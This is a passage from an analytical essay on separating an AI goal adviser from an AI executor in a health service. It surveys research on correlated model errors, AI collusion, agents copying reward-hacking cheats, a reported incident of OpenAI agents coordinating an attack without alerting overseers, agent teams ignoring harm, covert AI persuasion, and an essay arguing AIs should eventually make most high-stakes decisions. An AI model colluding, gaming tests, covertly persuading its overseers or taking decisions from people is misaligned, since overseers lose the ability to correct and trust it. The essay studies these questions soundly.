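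Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In the surgeon example, a checker with that correlation would expose only 40 of the adviser's 100 mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

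n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this gives about 1.4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine somewhat older models from seven families were worth about two independent judges. The comparable figure for human annotators was four to six. When all nine models agreed on an answer in the main test, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

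Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can still understate the risk that every model in a larger group will fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. The pairwise correlations had predicted fewer than half as many such problems.

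An adviser on goals has to make forecasts, and AI systems' errors may overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong.

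All these studies needed a right answer or a human judgement to compare the models with. If two advisers both rank waiting lists above rare diseases, they may have reached that view independently, or both may have learned it from similar text. The board cannot tell which from their agreement.

### Models that favour answers like their own

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

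This favouritism can arise from shared mistakes, without any loyalty between models. Kim and colleagues point out that an AI judge will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

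If the executor's plan assumes that rural patients will travel to city hospitals, an adviser that makes the same assumption will approve the plan, and may mark down a better one that sends surgeons to rural clinics. Goel and colleagues could not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

### Causes that two systems can share

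Safety engineers often use several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another still works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this could work for AI by assessing seven safety methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are relatively easy to add to current models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three fail under the same five conditions. One of these conditions is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is likely for questions such as whether waiting lists should take priority over rare diseases. An adviser trained on human feedback and an executor trained on AI feedback could therefore go wrong for the same reason.

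The three methods share these weaknesses largely because they all adjust a model already trained on a huge body of text. Another of the five conditions is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Research that Dung and Mai cite traces this to "evil" characters that models learn to represent during pre-training. Two developers that train on similar text could therefore both give their models this weakness.

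Dung and Mai judge that LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would avoid four of the five shared conditions because its training is so different. But it would have a high "safety tax", meaning the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. Private companies have little incentive to accept that loss if they fear falling behind, so competing developers tend to choose the same methods with a low safety tax. Dung and Mai's ratings are tentative judgements and do not come from experiments.

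### Whether the two systems might collude

Systems that collude coordinate because they gain from it, whereas a shared mistake need not benefit either system. For instance, the adviser might recommend an easy goal so that the executor earns its reward, while the executor exaggerates its results so that the board keeps the adviser. Training the two on different data would make shared mistakes less likely, but it would not remove the incentive to collude.

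Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable question-answering systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from that report, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder.

| Easier | Harder | In the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Only an adviser and an executor |
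| Collusion works even if some systems refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it | An honest report from either could expose it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Depends on the models and their rewards |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | The board can decide what passes between them |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little visibility | Purchasing continues for years |
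| Everyone knows the circumstances | Systems lack that knowledge | Either could learn them from shared records |

Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to create the harder conditions. Competing proposals give the user better options, varied critics find more faults, and a model that treats each question afresh gives more stable results. If each of ten critics independently has a 20% chance of exposing a deception, the chance that at least one does is about 89%. If the ten are copies that always act alike, the chance is only 20%.

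Critics answer that if 20 systems were much more capable than people and would all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way to cooperate. They might do so without communicating, if each could predict how the others reason. One reply is that developers could give some systems the aim of exposing the rest. But unless the two sides' aims were exactly opposed, some bargain could still benefit both, and developers do not know how to train exactly opposed aims reliably.

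This disagreement is mostly about systems far beyond today's, but Drexler's argument relies on many varied systems, so it fits a single adviser and a single executor poorly. Having many systems is not enough by itself either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted OpenAI. The agents could communicate freely and had been set the same test.

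### Bad habits that spread without an agreement

One system can also pick up another's bad behaviour just by reading its work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. An agent could stay honest by reporting the fault, or by handing in sound code and accepting that it would fail that one test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

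When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a message from the cheating agent endorsing the cheat made no difference, so the agents didn't need persuading to cheat.

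An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected one still shows them how because it contains code that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections, particularly if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat.

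The models differed greatly. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 that saw a cheat accepted reported the faulty test. Every task in the study was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The results suggest a risk in letting the adviser read the executor's files. Suppose the executor shortened the waiting list by removing patients who missed a telephone call, and this passed the audit. An adviser that reads this record may assume that removing patients is an acceptable way to cut waits, and recommend shortening waiting lists as a goal because it now looks easy. This could happen even if nobody rewarded the adviser for that advice and the two systems had not agreed on anything.

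### What more independence costs

Buying the adviser from another developer can remove a commercial conflict of interest, but it may do little to stop the two systems from making the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. For the health service, the main benefit of a second contract would therefore be avoiding commercial bias.

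Choosing a model with very different training can make errors more independent, with some loss of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. On one test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the best three-model panel. On a harder test, where the leading models were individually right only 68% of the time, the mixed panel did best. A weaker but different adviser may therefore be most useful on questions that the best models often get wrong.

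The health service can test how similar candidate systems are before it buys. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses file compression to compare how 38 models write. Two models' answers compress better together if they share patterns. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The comparison needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts, so nobody has to know which answers are right.

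Gorbett and colleagues offer another check that needs no answer key. The board asks each system whether the region can hire 200 surgeons by June, and separately whether it will fall short of 200. If both systems say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. The check misses cases where both systems consistently give the same wrong answer, and a model trained to be consistent will mostly make mistakes of that kind.

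Giving the two systems opposing incentives would discourage collusion. The developer could reward the adviser for finding faults in the executor's plans, but the adviser might then invent faults, as critics trained for debate have done. Rewarding only confirmed faults would avoid this, if the health service pays somebody to confirm them.

Separate memory is easy to arrange. In Vaid's experiments, when agents had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The health service could start the adviser each year with no memory of earlier years and give it the number of patients treated and the money spent, but not the executor's working files. The adviser would then miss useful details in those files,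 such as which hospitals had cancelled operations and why.

People can supply some of the independence that AI systems lack, because their mistakes overlap less with the models' mistakes. A doctor who treats rare diseases might spot a false claim that several models accept. An hour of that doctor's time costs much more than another AI opinion, so the board would have to save it for the few claims that could change its choice of aim.

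## The costs of separation and the case for a single system

Dividing the work between an adviser and an executor would have drawbacks even if the two were perfectly independent. Each would have information that the other lacked, and passing questions between them would take time. A single system avoids these problems but still has a conflict of interest.

### Handovers, delays and duplicated work

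Suppose the adviser reads patient records for a week and recommends putting operations first, mainly because several thousand people can't work while they wait for a new hip. The board adopts the aim "shorten the waiting lists". The executor receives only those four words and starts with cataract operations, which are cheaper. Neither system is biased, but the executor was never told the reason for the aim.

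*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loss a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. The paper compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

| Task | Team's performance relative to a single agent |
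|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing, with agents messaging one another directly | 9.2% better |
| Step-by-step planning in a game, with any kind of team | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can do in parallel. In the planning game, each step limits the next, so every agent needs information about what the others have done. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

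Choosing an aim and then buying operations is also a sequence, but it has one main handover instead of dozens, so the loss is probably much smaller than in the planning game, unless the executor has to go back to the adviser every week. Some of the teams' losses also came from splitting a fixed computing budget, which a health service could enlarge. And keeping knowledge in one place doesn't always improve results. American cardiologists who could both diagnose and treat patients cost more, but their patients ended up no healthier.

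Delay is harder to avoid. Suppose a private hospital offers 500 cheap operating slots, suitable only for eye surgery, if the health service replies by Friday. The board's aim doesn't specify whether cataract patients matter as much as people waiting for hip replacements. A single system could use the reasoning behind its original advice to answer. An executor that has to consult a separate adviser and then the board will probably lose the offer. The board could let it spend up to a million in total on patients who have waited over a year, but rules like this only cover situations that somebody foresaw.

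Duplicated work is the least important drawback of separation. Both systems have to read the same waiting lists, prices and staffing records. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a second reading that costs a million now would cost about 60,000 in two years. Hospital managers also have to answer both systems' questions, and their time won't get cheaper in the same way.

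### Goals that people understand only by pursuing them

Some philosophers doubt that people can settle on a goal first and work out how to reach it afterwards. John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can't judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. He used Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more pork. The villagers value the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it. For Dewey, an aim is a provisional guide that people revise as they find out what they must give up for it and what else it brings about.

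Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) describes one rational way to refine a vague end. When people meet a case that the end doesn't settle, they make the end more specific, choosing the version that fits best with everything else they value.

Suppose the executor contacts everyone waiting for a knee replacement and finds that a third of them would rather have physiotherapy now than surgery in a year. The board wanted shorter lists to reduce people's pain, but until then nobody had needed to distinguish the two goals. An adviser that saw only the totals would notice the list shrinking slowly and recommend hiring more surgeons.

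*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they can discuss a policy fluently while having a poor idea of whether it is feasible or how to recover if it fails. In brains, by contrast, prediction developed to serve action, and the results of action constantly correct it. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Later training on real tasks partly fixes the problem, but it also gives an executor its incentive to prefer easy goals.

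Dewey's argument shows that an adviser needs news from the people or systems doing the work, but not that it has to do the work itself. The board could learn about the physiotherapy from a monthly report if the executor realised it was worth reporting. But an executor told to buy operations might never ask about physiotherapy.

A single system has the opposite weakness. It is well placed to discover that the aim needs changing, but it can also change the aim to something easier, as the programming model did when it wrote its own tests. "Less pain" and "fewer names on the list" could both look like sensible refinements of the original aim. Someone with no stake in the purchasing should choose between them, and should hear about the problem while there is still money to reallocate.

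### When nobody is responsible for the whole result

If patients come to harm under a single system, the health service at least knows which product to investigate. With two systems, the adviser's supplier can blame the executor's purchasing, and the executor's supplier can blame the goal it was given. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a legal writer, argues that the liability rules now being developed for AI agents assume that one agent acted alone, while companies increasingly combine agents built by different firms.

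Dividing work among AI agents can also make the results less ethical. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which American regulators had penalised a company, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding cases in which an agent refused the job. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to drop the ethical limits that applied to the whole, and when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it.

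Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. The AI therefore had to decide how many missed cases a saving was worth, which makes the task closer to goal advice than most experiments with AI agents.

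Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a team did, with a manager dividing the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

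The researchers attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave an emergency to other bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so to discover that it was missing cases. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent's estimated advantage was 24.1 points, but it shrank to 3.9 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

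They then tried changing how the teams worked.

| Arrangement | Estimated gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| A safety lead and a written safety specification | 31.8 points |
| A safety lead alone | 26.4 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |
| A written safety specification alone | 15.2 points |
| A group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |

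The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from the Claude family, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

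These teams had eight workers, each with a piece of the job, but the same thing could happen with just an adviser and an executor. The executor might notice that rural patients were dropping off the list and assume that the adviser had allowed for it, while the adviser never saw the list. The most effective remedy in the experiment kept the team and put one member in charge of the result. A health service could do the same by making a named official answerable for what happens to patients, with the power to halt purchases, and by sending the executor the limits on the aim along with the aim itself.

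### Weighing bias against lost information

Economists have a model that measures bias and lost information on the same scale. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses how much a biased expert can tell somebody who knows about the bias. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through a simple version and compares taking the expert's advice with letting the expert decide.

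Suppose the board knows that the right amount to spend on operations is between 20 million and 80 million, with every amount equally likely, and that the rest should go to rare diseases. If we rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.1 is 6 million. The board's loss is the square of the error, so overspending by 12 million is four times as bad as overspending by 6 million.

A single system can identify the right amount to spend but is biased towards spending more. If it acts on its own judgement, it always overspends by its bias, b, and the loss is b². With a bias of 0.3, it overspends by 18 million and the loss is 0.09.

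Now suppose a separate adviser has a bias, b′, of only 0.05, or 3 million. It also knows the right amount, but it can only report to the board, which then decides. It can't credibly report an exact figure. If the board believed exact figures, an adviser that knew the right amount was 40 million would report 43 million. If the board learned to subtract 3 million, the adviser would report 46 million, and so on.

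But the adviser can credibly report a range. With this bias, the most informative set of reports has three ranges: 20 to 28 million, 28 to 48 million, and 48 to 80 million. The board then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 24, 38 or 64 million. The boundaries are set so that the adviser gains nothing by lying. If the right amount is 28 million, for example, the adviser wants 31 million, which is 7 million away from both 24 and 38 million.

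Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b′, here 12 million, because a report in favour of high spending is less believable from an adviser that likes high spending. This limits how many ranges fit. The number, N, is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b′ < 1.

With b′ at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so N is 3. The board's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b′²(N² − 1)/3.

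The first part is what the board would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. Here they are 0.0093 and 0.0067, so separation has cut the total loss from 0.09 to about 0.016.

But if the single system's bias had been only 0.1, its loss would have been 0.01, and separation would have made things worse. The single system would have overspent by 6 million every time, while the board's typical error with the separate adviser would have been about 7.6 million in either direction.

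| Separate adviser's bias | Ranges it can report | Board's loss | Single system does better if its bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.126 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.176 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.247 |

The less biased the single system is, the larger the share of its bias that separation has to remove. If the single system's bias is 0.247, separation has to cut it to 0.20, or by about a fifth, to do as well as the single system. If the bias is 0.057, separation has to remove more than four-fifths of it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. A principal should hand the decision to a better-informed agent unless their conflict is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

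A board also has simpler ways to deal with a very biased system. If it ignored all advice and always spent 50 million, it would lose 0.083, slightly less than the 0.09 it loses by trusting a system with a bias of 0.3. If it knew the bias, it could let the system choose but cap its spending on operations at 62 million. The loss would then be 0.054, by Ottaviani's formula, b² − 4b³/3.

### Who makes the decision in this model

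The calculation overstates the case for a single system because it assumes that the system makes the decision as well as carrying it out. If a board hears the system's advice and then decides for itself, it faces the same vague reports it would get from any other biased adviser. A board could also adopt a separate adviser's figure without question.

| AI | Loss if the AI's preferred figure is adopted | Loss if the board decides after hearing its advice |
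|---|---|---|
| Single system, bias 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| Single system, bias 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| Separate adviser, bias 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

The separate adviser does best in both columns. Information gets lost between the adviser and the board, regardless of which system does the purchasing. So the model supports trusting a nearly unbiased AI with the decision, whichever system then places the orders. The board might accept that on a technical question, but if the choice were between two groups of patients, it would be giving up the decision it exists to make.

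The separate adviser's figures also hold only if the executor spends exactly what the board decides and the adviser knows as much as the single system does. An executor that always spent an extra 6 million on operations would raise the loss from 0.016 to 0.026. If the adviser knows less because it never sees the purchasing, its own errors add to the loss.

The board and the adviser are also very calculating in this model. An AI trained to be honest might just report the right amount, and the board would then lose nothing. Ottaviani considers what happens when some customers take advice at face value and the adviser can't tell which ones do. In one possible outcome, the adviser adds b/(1 − p) to the true figure, where p is the share of customers who see through the exaggeration. If half do, an adviser with a bias of 3 million reports 6 million too much. The shrewd boards subtract 6 million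 and learn the true figure, while the trusting ones overspend by 6 million. An AI adviser sold to hundreds of health services would probably have customers of both kinds.

Economists have found ways to reduce the loss without handing over the decision. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that occasional random errors in the messages can help, because they change how strongly the board reacts to each report. They also describe work in which a second round of conversation or an impartial mediator helps. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that, for some levels of conflict, the decider does better by hearing the advice through a go-between with the opposite bias than by delegating. In the health service, this could mean passing a recommendation for operations through an AI that leans towards rare diseases. These results are about ideal reasoners, so nobody should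 expect current AI models to follow them closely.

### Competition favours agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that AI systems that act would displace those that only advise. Agents can do more and work faster because they don't wait for a person, and they can learn more by choosing what to look at or try next. Even if everyone agreed that advisers were safer, each company would still gain by building an agent.

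Steve Byrnes accepted in 2019 that the incentive exists but thought it a poor reason to give up on oracles. He argued that however safe a design is, somebody will be able to make a more powerful and less safe one, so developers and governments will eventually have to agree on a limit. Inspectors can check a rule that an AI may only display text on a screen. It is much harder to define how restricted an agent must be, and a rogue employee could easily remove an agent's instruction to ask for permission. Commenters replied that organisations would pass any such limit through small upgrades that each looked harmless. They also pointed to high-frequency trading, where leaving people out gives an advantage by saving time.

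By 2026 the market had mostly gone the way Gwern predicted, with the leading companies selling single systems. There are reasons to expect more of this. Genewein and colleagues point out that as AI makes other work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them grows. A board that meets once a month is one such bottleneck. Software around the model used to control which tools to use, what to remember and when to stop, and people could read and alter that software. *The Cartesian Cut* describes how models learn to make these decisions themselves as developers train them on the results of long tasks. Developers may also increasingly sell the model and its software as one package. The paper predicts that this will continue unless somebody deliberately resists it, and that outsiders will have less control. A health service that wanted only an adviser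 might then struggle to find a good one.

Separation is still possible, because the executor is also an agent. Organisations that execute slowly fall behind their competitors, but the health service can let its executor work as fast as any rival's. The service loses little by taking three weeks to decide on an aim that will last a year. The pressure against separation is much stronger where priorities change by the hour, as in trading or defence against cyberattacks.

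### The argument for one reflective agent

So far, the case for a single system has been about convenience and cost. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a moral case. Its pseudonymous author, then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions and to change their own values when they find good arguments for doing so. Such an AI would advise, decide and execute, which goes well beyond a single system that answers to a board.

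The argument's first premise is that AIs could become better decision-makers than people. Developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty, which evolution did not, and AIs could also be more intelligent and much faster. The next premise is that mistakes about values could make the future far worse. For example, some philosophers think that adding any happy life makes the world better, while others think it does so only if the life is happy enough. A future that is ideal on one of these views could be nearly worthless or even bad on the other. Nearly every past society also did things that later generations found appalling, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception.

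The premise most relevant to separation is that people would ignore good advice. Many people who conclude that they ought to stop eating meat keep eating it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would probably do nothing if an AI adviser told them that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency. The most valuable advice is likely to be what people least want to hear, because they have already made the changes they don't mind making. Giving people the final say would then be like letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

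Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over:

- strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims
- skill at philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers
- willingness to keep revising their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions when less was at stake, such as running a company

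Current AIs don't meet them, as the essay accepts, and people should first go through a period of deciding in consultation with AI.

The chess comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Anybody can check that Carlsen beats beginners, because the rules of chess determine who wins, but there is no such test for the board's choice of aim. Professional philosophers could judge how well the AI argues, but they disagree about the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog leaves a full answer to later essays and thinks even an improved version of today's Claude would choose better than people do.

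The condition about hidden aims is also in tension with the condition about revising values. Developers usually check an AI by comparing its behaviour with what people want. An AI that had discovered a moral truth nobody else accepted would fail that check, as would one whose reasoning had gone wrong. Ball and colleagues' claim that intelligence can't be separated from judgement doesn't resolve this tension, because an AI that needs judgement to be safe may still have bad judgement.

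A company or government that could retrain the AI would hold all the power that people had handed over to it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or requiring the leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, with investigators checking for collusion. Requiring agreement would bring back some of the separation that a single agent was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also protect people less than it appears to, since models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

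Many people would object even if the AI always chose well, because they think those who live with a decision have a right to make it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already delegate most decisions to representatives, and that what matters may be how good the decisions are. But voters can remove their representatives. The essay recommends a legal process for taking power back from AIs if the handover comes early, though this would work only if the AIs, which by then would be running most institutions, complied.

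The essay proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. A health service can't make a similar division, because all its patients live with the result of its decisions. The nearest equivalent might be to let a single system choose the aim for a small part of the budget, say 2 million of the 100 million, and compare its choices with the board's over several years. This would provide some of the record that the sixth condition requires. Someone other than the AI would still have to judge whether its choices were better, and would need advice from a system that had no part in making them.

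## How an adviser can control decisions without acting

If the health service's board always does what its adviser recommends, the adviser determines what the executor buys. This weakens the case for separating the two roles, which relies partly on the idea that the harm an AI can do is limited if it only gives advice.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal who can overrule a subordinate will often approve the subordinate's proposal instead, because the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. An uninformed principal who rejected the proposal might pick something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

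Suppose the board makes 20 decisions about aims in a year and follows the adviser's recommendation every time. That record doesn't show who decided, because the board might have made the same choices without advice. Now suppose the members had written down their preferences before reading each recommendation. If they already agreed with the adviser in 19 cases, they mostly made their own decisions. If they disagreed in eight and switched every time, the adviser decided those eight. If they would have approved the opposite recommendation just as readily in each case, the adviser made all 20 decisions.

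Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a sensible board could end up in this position. Count an aim as worth 1 if a fully informed board would choose it, and 0 otherwise. The board's expected benefit is

E + (1 − E) × e × α − cost of the board's own research,

where E is the chance that the board works out the right aim for itself, e is the chance that the adviser finds an aim to recommend, and α is the chance that this aim is also the right one for the board. With invented figures of 20% for E, 95% for e and 70% for α, the adviser has real authority over 76% of decisions. Leaving aside the cost of research, the board can expect a benefit of 0.73, compared with 0.20 if it had no adviser. It does well to rubber-stamp, even though it adopts the wrong aim about 23% of the time.

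A better adviser strengthens this effect. With these figures, research that raised E by 10 percentage points would add 0.034 to the board's benefit. If α were 95%, the same research would add only 0.010. The more the board can trust its adviser, the less it gains from its own research, so it will probably do less. If the developer then releases a version that favours different aims, the board will have trouble noticing the change.

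Overload and urgency also give subordinates more real authority, according to Aghion and Tirole. An AI adviser can cause this overload, since it can write recommendations faster than a board that meets once a month can read them.

### AI against expert persuaders

An adviser can also gain control by changing the minds of people who already have a view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

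| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the subjects and spent about eight hours researching them. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. They matched it only when the researchers slowed it to human writing speed and limited its messages to about 50 words.

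The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader had made false claims. The board could therefore weaken its adviser's influence by limiting the length of its answers. But even the slowed AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, which could matter in a close vote.

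Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading would do little to protect the health service, because the board votes soon after it hears the advice and the aim then lasts for a year. It is more reassuring that a goal adviser would not normally be instructed to persuade, as these AIs were.

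### Covert and open persuasion

A supplier could secretly give an adviser such instructions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and each user in one of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their opinion.

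Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everybody $1,500 a month, the covert argument's effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations where basic income might come up, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect among them would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations, but most of those users saw just a few brief mentions.

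An AI assistant that dropped hints about waiting lists into unrelated conversations would therefore probably change little. But a board that asks which aim should come first raises the subject itself, as users did in an earlier test by Velez and colleagues. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to the board's own question could therefore have several times the effect of eight weeks of hints.

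### How far people follow moral advice

Choosing between 20,000 operations and treatment for 250 patients also depends on moral principles, which AI can influence too. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that favoured whatever produced the most total well-being. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and moved towards its principles. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.73 in their concern for total well-being.

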